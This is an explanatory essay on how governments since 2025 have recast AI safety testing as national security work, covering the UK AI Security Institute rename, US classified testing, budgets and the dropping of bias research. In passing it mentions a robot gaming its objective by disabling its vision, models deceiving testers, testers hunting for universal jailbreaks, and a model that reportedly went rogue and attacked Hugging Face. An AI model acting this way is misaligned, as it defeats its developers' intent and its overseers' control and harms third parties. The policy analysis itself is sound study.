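# The securitization of AI safety work: effects on risk priorities and accountability

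## What does it mean to securitize AI safety work?

The securitization of AI safety work is governments' shift, since 2025, toward treating the testing and study of advanced AI as a matter of national security. Critics say the shift narrows the range of dangers officials examine and keeps their findings from the public. Defenders answer that only security agencies have the classified information, staff and authority the work needs. The term comes from the study of international relations, where securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures, such as secrecy, outside ordinary politics.

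### What government AI safety institutes do

AI safety work began mostly in civilian institutions. In November 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), under its science ministry. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions: testing the most advanced AI models, researching ways to make them safer, and sharing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. AISI is not a regulator. The government gave it no say over whether a company releases a model and did not ask it to certify models as safe, and it depends on developers for access to their systems.

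Testing, which the field calls "evaluation", means giving a model tasks and recording what it does. Some tests measure ability. AISI found, as Computer Weekly reported, that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% not long before. Other tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats all of a model's safety rules, and the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

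Other governments built similar bodies, and in 2024 these formed a network. Its ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members agree on methods and sometimes test together. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one joint exercise, in which they checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and now calls its subject "measurement, evaluation and science".

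### Misuse, misalignment and societal harms

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when a criminal has a model write code for a cyberattack. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that is assigned to keep a place free of mess and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The extreme case of misalignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Societal harms arise from ordinary use, without misuse or misalignment. For example, people who come to depend on AI tools may think less critically, according to early findings reported by the German outlet heise in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

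These categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a similar division into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that a risk may fall under several headings. The British founding paper lists persuasion twice among its planned tests, once with abilities that would help malicious actors, next to large-scale disinformation, and once with societal impacts, next to privacy harms and biased outputs. The ability is the same in both places, but only the first involves a culprit. A security-minded institute might therefore keep studying persuasion for years but stop asking how persuasive chatbots affect people whom nobody is attacking.

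### Safety and security

English distinguishes "safety" from "security", while Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both. Qi and colleagues distinguish them by what needs protection. Safety work protects the world from the AI system, whatever triggers the harm, while security work protects the system from attackers, who might, for example, poison its training data or extract private records it has memorized.

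Accidents and attackers call for different reasoning. For accidents, an engineer can collect known failures, estimate how common each is, and train the model to reduce the average loss. Safety work usually takes this approach, which is called minimizing the expected loss. An attacker, however, chooses the failure, so a fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses can occur every time after somebody learns how to trigger it. The average loss is then a poor guide to the risk. Security work is instead a minimax game, in which the defender minimizes the largest loss that an attacker could inflict.

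Safety work and security work depend on each other. If an attacker strips a model of its safeguards and the model then hurts someone, a security breach has led to a harm that safety work exists to prevent. Security is therefore often a precondition of safety. But a defence that fails against attackers can still be useful. A filter that a skilled attacker beats in an afternoon may still prevent most accidents among ordinary users. An organization that judges every measure by whether it stops skilled attackers will be tempted to discard the filter. Qi and colleagues give this as one way that merging the two fields can leave one of them "on the back burner".

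The paper's real cases, though, mostly show a focus on safety leading to neglect of security. By the paper's count, one developer's technical report on a large language model used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about attacks on AI. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a safety framework for medical devices, but it had to issue separate guidance in 2014 before makers would reliably consider cybersecurity. So there is decent evidence that a safety mandate can lead to neglect of security. The worry since 2025 is that a security mandate leads to neglect of safety, and the paper offers a plausible mechanism for this but no case.

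"AI security" also has more than one meaning. In 2023 the UK government defined it much as Qi and colleagues do, as the protection of AI systems from attack, while "AI safety" covered the prevention of all harms, "deliberate or accidental". When ministers changed the institute's name in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* instead discussed crime and the risks that AI poses to national security. In this second sense, the AI system is a possible weapon and the country needs protection. Cisco, the network equipment company, complained in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently. An argument that "AI needs more security" can therefore be right about stolen models and poisoned data without showing whether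 an intelligence agency should run the tests.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory uses "security" in the sense of national security. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver set out the core of the theory in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, then developed it fully with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998). Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. They asked how an issue comes to count as a security threat and what people may then do that they could not do before, whereas traditional security scholars had mostly asked how large a threat was and how to meet it.

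Securitization starts when a speaker, usually someone who can speak for the state, says that something of value will not survive unless the government acts at once. The theory calls the valued thing the "referent object". It is classically the state, but it can be a nation's identity or, in some later work, all of humanity. Wæver treats the statement as a "speech act", an utterance that does something, as a promise does. By saying "security", the official claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. The claim remains only a "securitizing move" unless an audience accepts it. That audience may be a legislature, the public or a small circle of officials. If it accepts the claim, the speaker may take exceptional measures that break otherwise binding rules, such as secrecy, detention without trial or spending without the usual scrutiny.

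A politicized issue differs from a securitized one in that governments decide about it and spend money on it openly, and opponents are free to argue that it costs too much. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme in which normal politics justifies trade-offs against other goods, while the language of existential threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. A language of risk falls between the two and justifies precautions, such as safety margins, without naming an enemy. AISI's original mission, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, fits this middle category. A strict reader of the theory would therefore hesitate to call the institute of 2023 securitized, even though its founders planned from the start to draw on defence and intelligence expertise.

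Wæver suspected that scholars would do more good by helping to take issues off the security agenda than by adding to it. He called this desecuritization and summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" His main case was Cold War Europe, where the communist governments of the East could block almost any contact with the West or demand from their citizens by treating it as a threat to the state. In his account, Western supporters of détente made progress by coaxing those governments into handling such matters as ordinary problems.

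Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closest to the dispute over AI. Around 1990, campaigners and ministers had begun to speak of "environmental security", hoping that the word would bring urgency and money. Wæver collected reasons to doubt this approach. Security thinking developed around contests of will between states, whereas pollution is mostly unintended. It favours centralized responses by powerful state bodies, which suit few environmental problems. It also encourages people to look for the danger abroad, which distracts them from their own part in causing it. Much of this also applies to misaligned AI models, since a developer who trains a model with the wrong aims has attacked nobody, and the fault is the developer's own. But a model that deceives its testers does behave somewhat like an opponent, and people trained to catch liars might be rather good at testing it.

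The best argument for securitization also comes from the environmental debate. Wæver quotes Buzan's argument that the security label is a useful way of signalling danger and setting priorities. Desecuritization has a drawback if ordinary politics is slow and the danger is real. Wæver's preference for it is a judgement about which error is worse, and someone who expects AI-assisted attacks on power grids within the year may reasonably judge differently.

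### Securitization without a speech

A standard objection to the Copenhagen School is that it focuses too much on dramatic moments. Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, whose work Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, argue that much securitization happens through office routine, as police officers, border guards and intelligence staff share databases, training and a sense of what matters. Bigo argues that in Europe they brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading, and that treating all four as security problems pushed aside other ways to see them, such as social inequality. This did not require a minister to declare an emergency. Tugba Basaran, another scholar in this line, showed that governments used quite banal legislation to create airport waiting zones, where travellers have fewer rights. She concluded that exceptional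 measures cannot be the test of whether securitization has occurred.

The objection is strong for a subject as technical as model testing, where a form or a staffing rule may matter more than any speech. But if routine work by security professionals is enough, every contact between a civilian institute and an intelligence agency counts as securitization, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. A workable compromise is to keep the exceptional measure as the test, which in practice usually means secrecy or exemption from normal scrutiny, and to accept that such a measure may be introduced in a memo rather than a speech.

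The original theory is also vague about the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde never made clear how to tell whether an audience had accepted a claim. One remedy is to separate moral support from a formal mandate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair, then prime minister, failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament that let him act. For AI testing, the audience that matters may be even smaller, consisting of a few ministers and the handful of companies whose models the testers need.

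Suppose a civilian institute tests how well a new model can break into computer networks, and publishes the score, the method and the method's weak points. University researchers rerun the test and find that the score is too low, because the testers gave the model too little time. A newspaper asks the developer why it released the model anyway. Officials, legislators and companies argue about whether to do anything, so hacking by AI is now a politicized issue.

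A year later the institute tests the next model. This time a minister says that hostile states could use the results to choose their weapons, and that the country's power and water supplies are at risk. The minister is the speaker, and the referent object is the country, through its infrastructure. The audience is the cabinet and the developer, and both agree. The exceptional measure is classification, which means that only people with a security clearance may read the report. The model might be no more dangerous than the last one, but outsiders can no longer discover that the testers gave it too little time.

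Two variations show what counts as securitization. In the first, the institute still publishes its score and method but withholds the attack code. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for something like this, which the AI Security Institute describes as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators explain what they did but withhold sensitive datasets and the details of jailbreaks. This is ordinary prudence, because outsiders can see roughly what is missing and dispute it. In the second, no minister says anything, but the testers borrow secret test problems from an intelligence agency, whose rules make the report secret too. This is securitization on Bigo's account, though someone who only read ministers' speeches would miss it.

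### Relocation and reframing

Governments have securitized AI safety work in two ways. The first is relocation, which moves the work into a security agency or a process run by one. The United States did this in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. The second is reframing, which keeps the work in a civilian body but rewrites its mandate in security terms. Britain rewrote the mandate of its AI Safety Institute this way when it renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI remains civilian and, according to its official page, is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

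Relocation and reframing should have different effects. Relocation changes the rules under which people work, such as who may join the staff, who may read a report and which legislative committee may ask about it. Reframing leaves most of those rules alone but changes what managers put first when money and time run short. If that is right, secrecy should grow mainly where the work has moved, while a narrower choice of risks could appear under either arrangement. Comparing Britain and the United States tests this only roughly, because the two countries also differ in their politics, their budgets and their ties to AI companies. The two forms can also blend. A reframed institute that takes on more cleared staff and more secret data is partway to relocation, even if it has not formally moved.

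### Two claims to test

One of critics' two main charges is that a security mandate narrows the focus. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the renamed British institute would limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator". It compared this to ignoring the safety of an airplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The group published this in the week of the change, so it was making a prediction from a press release. There was contrary evidence even then. In a letter to Parliament from DSIT, the science ministry, the minister Peter Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors.

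Neither text settles the matter, because an institute can easily write a mandate without following it. How it uses its people and money is better evidence. The charge gains support if the share of staff, grants and published tests devoted to misalignment or societal harms falls after the change, and gains more if bodies that kept a broad remit show no such fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a useful example of a broad agenda, since it includes both loss of control and effects on society in risk assessment. A steady or rising share would weaken the charge, as would signs that the work on misuse grew with new money and displaced nothing. Misalignment and societal harms also need to be counted separately, since an institute could drop bias and privacy altogether while doing more on loss of control. Timing can mislead too, because models have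 become much better at hacking, and any sensible institute would have spent more on cyber tests whatever its name.

The other charge is that accountability weakens because outsiders can no longer find out what the testers did or hold anyone responsible for it. Evidence for this would include reports that stop appearing or lose their methods sections, developers and officials who decline to answer legislators' questions, and mistakes that surface only through leaks. Evidence against it would include detailed publications that outside researchers can check, or a committee with security clearance that questions the testers and gets them to change course. A closed committee makes officials answer to the legislature but tells the public little. The number of reports is weak evidence either way, because an agency that can keep results secret chooses which ones to publish.

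The two harms need not occur together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, rates AISI's accountability "adequate" because of its published evaluations and free testing software, but holds that the change of name put civil society's concerns out of scope. These are one paper's judgements, but they fit what one would expect when work is reframed without being relocated. In 2023, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations", but said in the same paragraph that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests require "very sensitive knowledge". It also promised to share the institute's findings "appropriately". Any loss of openness since then is therefore a loss from a starting point where officials already decided what the public would see.

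## Why do governments turn to security agencies, and what do they gain?

Governments might hand AI testing to security agencies because the tests need secrets and skills that only those agencies have. They might also do it out of habit, because rivalry with other states already shapes how officials see new technologies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied this habit by examining how American institutions talk about AI.

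### How American institutions talk about AI

The two researchers collected 25 speech acts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. Each text had to come through an established channel and from someone with power or recognized expertise. They found the government texts by searching the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The press articles came from CNN and *The New York Times*.

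They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only seven times, which suggests that writers who see AI as a risk turn to regulation.

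The main comparison is between two official texts. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20% of all codings and "militarization" under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up about 3% and militarization about 11%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Scientists mostly described a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing known as macrosecuritization. Two of the 25 texts used no security language.

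Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer several drivers from these patterns. Rivalry between great powers and the outlook of defence institutions push officials to describe AI as a threat. Administrative agencies that already have regulatory tools tend to treat AI as one more risk to manage. The president's politics may also matter, since most of the threat texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's own orders does not fit the pattern.

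The researchers also expect securitization to divert money from other priorities and encourage rivals to rush. In an extreme case, one state might attack another's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. But security motives can also benefit outsiders, since a government that forces its AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models from criminals. On balance, they prefer that governments manage AI as a risk within ordinary policymaking.

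A sample of 25 texts can show that both vocabularies exist and that different institutions favour different ones, but not how common security language is, because the search selected documents that discussed security or risk. The evidence on drivers is also thin, because a national security commission will write about adversaries whatever led to its creation. The study reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way, and the latest texts it cites are from 2024, before the changes in Britain and the United States. Its conclusions about consequences rest mostly on theory and on analogies such as biological weapons, and hardly at all on the 25 texts.

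The study gives a reason to expect a defence agency to describe AI as a threat. There is a separate, fairly strong case that such an agency would also test AI better.

### Classified knowledge

To score a test, the tester has to know the right answer. Judging whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing the facts that would-be bomb makers lack, which governments keep secret. A tester without access to them could raise the alarm over a textbook account of fission, or miss a correct design detail because no public source confirms it. Similarly, an agency that breaks into foreign networks knows which hacking techniques work against real defences, while a public test may consist of puzzles that were in the model's training data. The classified cyber tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence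 Innovation and Security*, fit this reasoning.

The best-documented example is nuclear. In April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous information out of a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of such testing, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the two began to develop safeguards together. The NNSA listed signs that a nuclear conversation is becoming dangerous, and they used the list to build an automatic filter. FedScoop reported that the filter separates harmless conversations from worrying ones with 96% accuracy. To protect users'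 privacy, they tested it on about 300 invented prompts, so its accuracy on real conversations may differ.

Here the weapons specialists did the work that required secret information, and the company did the rest. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, the White House planned a similar division of labour for the whole government. It put the Commerce Department's civilian institute in charge of unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously. It told the NSA to build classified cyber tests, and it gave nuclear risk entirely to the Energy Department. Every agency that tested models had to share its results with the civilian institute within 30 days.

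With this kind of access, the institute's staff might have received a verdict without the reasons for it, because the duty to share was subject to the rules that protect classified information. They would also have depended on an agency with other priorities. A government can reasonably want one team to design a test, run it and interpret the result. For nuclear weapons, that team probably does belong in the weapons agency, because nearly everything about the test is secret. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because AISI, a civilian body, already measures how much AI models help hackers, and such a body could get some of the secrets involved through a few cleared colleagues.

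### Cleared staff and secure computers

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to red-team the top models, or test them by attacking them. The article names no source for this claim. It notes that tens of thousands of people work at the compound that holds the agency's headquarters, but presumably most of them do not test language models.

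Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the record of CAISI, the civilian centre housed in the standards institute NIST. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Three months later the NSA was still negotiating for what its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, called "access to all the models". Kosiba would not confirm that any developer had let the agency use an unreleased model, Bennet (2026) reported in *Tim Kosiba*. An intelligence official's refusal to confirm this is weak evidence that the NSA lacked such access, and by December VandeHei was reporting that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

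VandeHei's claim is more plausible for codebreaking. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Judging how serious that is requires professional codebreakers, which the NSA has. CAISI would probably have struggled to make that judgment alone.

CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Britain hired security experts into its AI Security Institute and did not have to move the institute to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, policy and operations teams with people from the national security community, and an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ.

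Security agencies also face the main obstacle to hiring, which is pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. The NSA recruits from the same small pool, and its recruits also need security clearances. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House asked defence and intelligence agencies to speed up clearances because the agencies were short of AI talent.

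The need for secure computers is a better argument for relocation. Developers often give CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed, which would be dangerous if stolen. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI that would stay in the Commerce Department and have its own high-security computers. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, at least 15 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. An agency that already owns such computers could start sooner and more cheaply, but a civilian centre that can borrow time on them would get much of the same saving.

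### Authority with companies and departments

Test findings matter only if somebody acts on them. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration, after the warnings about encryption, asked the AI companies to pause that line of work, and that it had rejected or pulled back several models. If so, going through security agencies gave the US government influence over releases that AISI was never meant to have.

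The source of this influence is not obvious. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which models count as especially capable at hacking, but Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Companies that comply must have other motives. They may want government contracts, fear formal regulation, or believe an agency that knows what foreign codebreakers can do. VandeHei does not explain the pressure, and he could not establish whether every company had paused.

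Authority is the most promising reason to move the work to a security agency, because companies' responses depend on who is asking, and authority is harder to share with an institute than secret information. But the companies had taken their news about encryption to CAISI as well as to the NSA, and the request to pause came from the administration. A civilian tester with the president's support might have delivered the same message. AISI already works somewhat like this. It cites backing from the prime minister's office, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and developers let it test models before release.

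A security mission does not guarantee cooperation either. The US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks had as good a claim as anyone in government to see Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. But according to the think tank IFP, the agency still lacked access weeks after the model's release.

### Money and political protection

The remaining argument for the security route is that a new label might protect safety work politically. US Vice President JD Vance criticized AI safety efforts at a summit in Paris shortly before Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025. In *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, MacKenzie reports that Brad Carson, president of the AI policy advocacy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, was relaxed about the name so long as the work continued. Carson argued that safety and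 security "go hand in hand" because unsafe AI makes a country less secure and neglecting national security makes its people less safe.

Carson is right that the two overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was both a safety failure and a cyberattack. But he does not say what a manager with a fixed budget should cut, or settle whether the security label brings in more money. The US record suggests that the label alone does not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted the US centre's mandate toward national security in June 2025. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund,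 spread over two years, which predated the new mandate.

| Budget or proposal | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | FedScoop |
| US centre, including the loan | about $15 million | IFP |
| House bill to put the centre into law | $20 million | FedScoop |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| Estimated cost of all the centre's assigned tasks | $84 million | IFP |
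| British institute | £66 million (about $89 million) | AI Security Institute |

The British institute therefore has nearly nine times the US centre's regular budget, or about six times if the loan counts. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), puts the US figure at one-eighth of the British one. The gap is far wider relative to total government spending: IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. Both bodies now have security mandates, so the mandate cannot explain the difference. These figures also exclude any spending by the NSA and GCHQ on their own model testing, so total US spending may have risen even though the civilian centre's budget did not.

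There is some evidence that security language helps attract funding. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $16 million of new money for rapid tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and similar work, though this is only a request. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, without saying over what period. The money came under the heading "AI Security", alongside £165 million for defences against biological threats. Research on how AI will change jobs, a societal concern, got £10 million a year. But the British increase also followed a series of alarming incidents, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to concern over OpenAI and Anthropic models involved in security incidents during tests.

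Political protection is harder to judge. The Trump administration might have closed the US centre if it had kept "safety" in its name, in which case the new mandate saved it. But the mandate has not brought stability. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

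Safety has also been part of the argument in Congress for a bigger budget. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to put the centre into law, told the July hearing that the centre would probably need close to $100 million a year. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, which he called a "loss of control".

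## What did Britain's institute give up when "safety" became "security"?

Britain's institute has clearly cut back one area since its 2023 plans, judging by its research since February 2025: work on bias and discrimination, which was small to begin with. Research on persuasion and emotional dependence continued and seems to have grown. The institute has far more money than its American counterpart, but the size of its budget does not show which risks the money goes to.

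### The scope in 2023

When the Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023, ministers promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

In the founding paper, the UK government divided the institute's testing into four areas. Three were abilities that help malicious actors, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The fourth, societal impacts, covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The government also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. It expected staff to build on existing work by organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

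The institute did test models for bias. In the main experiment, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They had a language model play the teenager's friend and recommend a career, then checked whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian. The researchers chose careers because biased advice there could reduce a user's earnings. They also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models, and found that the pictures had improved but still showed stereotypes.

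The institute prepared these modest demonstrations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit to show policymakers the state of the field, and it warned that demonstrations like these were not robust evaluations. The diplomat result is one striking example and does not show how often models give such advice.

The emphasis had begun to shift within three months. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), a progress report by the institute's chair, described the societal work as studying how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for. It did not mention bias. Four days later the institute published the diplomat result, but said its next societal studies would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. By May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, its first technical post on model tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology,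 safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts, though the institute still listed "impacts on society" among its tests when it looked back on its first year.

### What ministers added and excluded

Peter Kyle, the Labour science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Most of the UK government's announcement described additions to the institute's work and partnerships. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess models' scientific abilities with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

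The announcement stated in half a sentence that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion unless the institute had already stopped studying bias.

Kyle's reason, given in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This is a fair worry about some research on bias, which depends on contested ideas of fairness, but it applies poorly to the career experiment. The researchers there measured how much the advice changed with the parents' income, leaving readers free to judge whether the difference was harmful. Research on persuasion is just as political, and Kyle did not rule that out.

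Kyle's exclusion of freedom of speech is odder than his exclusion of bias, because the 2023 paper did not list speech among the subjects for testing. He was ruling out work that the institute had never planned to do. One guess is that he was responding to people who suspected that AI safety was a euphemism for censorship, and that he dropped bias along with freedom of speech.

### Two quite different objections

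Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gives the fullest account of the complaint by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security and welcomed quick action on crime. But he objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's remit, and that a narrower institute might leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He also wanted somebody to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

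Birtwistle's point about bias is based on the government's own words, so there is little to dispute. He also feared, more broadly, that the institute might look "exclusively" at a far narrower set of risks. The institute's later research can be used to test that prediction.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She welcomed the prospect of Britain's institute investigating the dangers, such as adversaries extracting sensitive training data from a military model. But she feared that superficial tests would lead to such systems being declared safe before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

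Khlaaf read more into the defence partnership than the government had announced, since its stated purpose was to assess models' scientific abilities, not to approve military systems. Her point about independence was stronger. The government announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic, and the announcement included a friendly quotation from the company's chief executive. A different government unit had negotiated the agreement, but Anthropic's models were among those the institute tested. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience, so a large AI company now has a part in its work on societal harms too. An institute that depends on developers for access would face doubts about its independence whether its name said "safety" or "security".

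### Had the work always centred on security?

The government first replied to its critics that little had changed. Ten days after the speech, Kyle said in a written statement on the AI Security Institute that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth also said that the institute's focus had been the same "from the start".

A critic of the new name partly agrees with them. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". She thought the new name achieved little and would have preferred an institute that promoted the use of AI. The Conservatives had already argued, in the UK government's 2023 *AI Safety Summit introduction*, that existing international and domestic processes were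 the best place to address misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Kyle's position that bias belongs elsewhere was therefore not new, although that document set the agenda for a summit and did not govern the institute.

The reply is about half right. Most of the tests the institute published before 2025 did concern misuse and autonomous systems. But bias was in the founding mandate, staff had run experiments on it, and the institute had hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead its societal work. By saying "always", Kyle leaves out this history and obscures the practical difference between neglecting a subject and excluding it. Before February 2025, a researcher at the institute who wanted to repeat the career experiment on a new model could cite the founding paper as justification. Afterwards, the researcher would have had to explain why a minister's public statement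 did not apply.

### Who looks for bias now?

The second reply was that the department handled bias "in other places". Kyle (2025) named two in his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias that address both the software and the people around it. The other was the department's work on AI assurance, which covers ways for an organization to check its AI systems and show others that they are trustworthy.

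There is a decent case for moving work on discrimination out of the institute. Discrimination mostly happens when an employer, a bank or a police force uses a system, and people who know hiring or policing may be better at finding it than people who test chatbots. But many employers may build on the same few models. If a model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, it makes sense to find that out once, before thousands of firms have put it into their products.

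Neither programme obviously does this. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports ways to fix bias, whereas the institute's experiment tested for it. Assurance comes closer, but Kyle described its aim as safe and responsible adoption across the economy. It was hardly a replacement, since the department already had a collection of assurance techniques in 2023, when ministers decided that the new institute should study bias as well. Kyle announced no new money for either programme in the letter or the statement, and he did not ask either to take over the institute's tests. There is little public sign that either has tested frontier models for bias since. Birtwistle had said it was unclear whether a plan still existed, and this remained largely unclear after Kyle's answer.

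### What the institute still studies

After the change, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which has six areas. Three of them, cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science, fit a security mandate easily. A fourth, autonomous systems, covers AI that acts without proper human control. The other two are societal. Human Influence covers how AI persuades or deceives its users, or leads them to become emotionally attached to it. Societal Resilience, which the institute started in 2025, covers the effects of AI's spread through the economy, including overreliance, unreliable answers that damage people's health, and changes in the labour market.

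The institute is inconsistent about how it chooses subjects. In one passage, it gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security. In another, the risks must do both. Emotional dependence on chatbots qualifies easily under the first wording and barely under the second. One word is too little evidence for a broad conclusion, but a manager who wanted to cut the societal teams could cite the stricter version.

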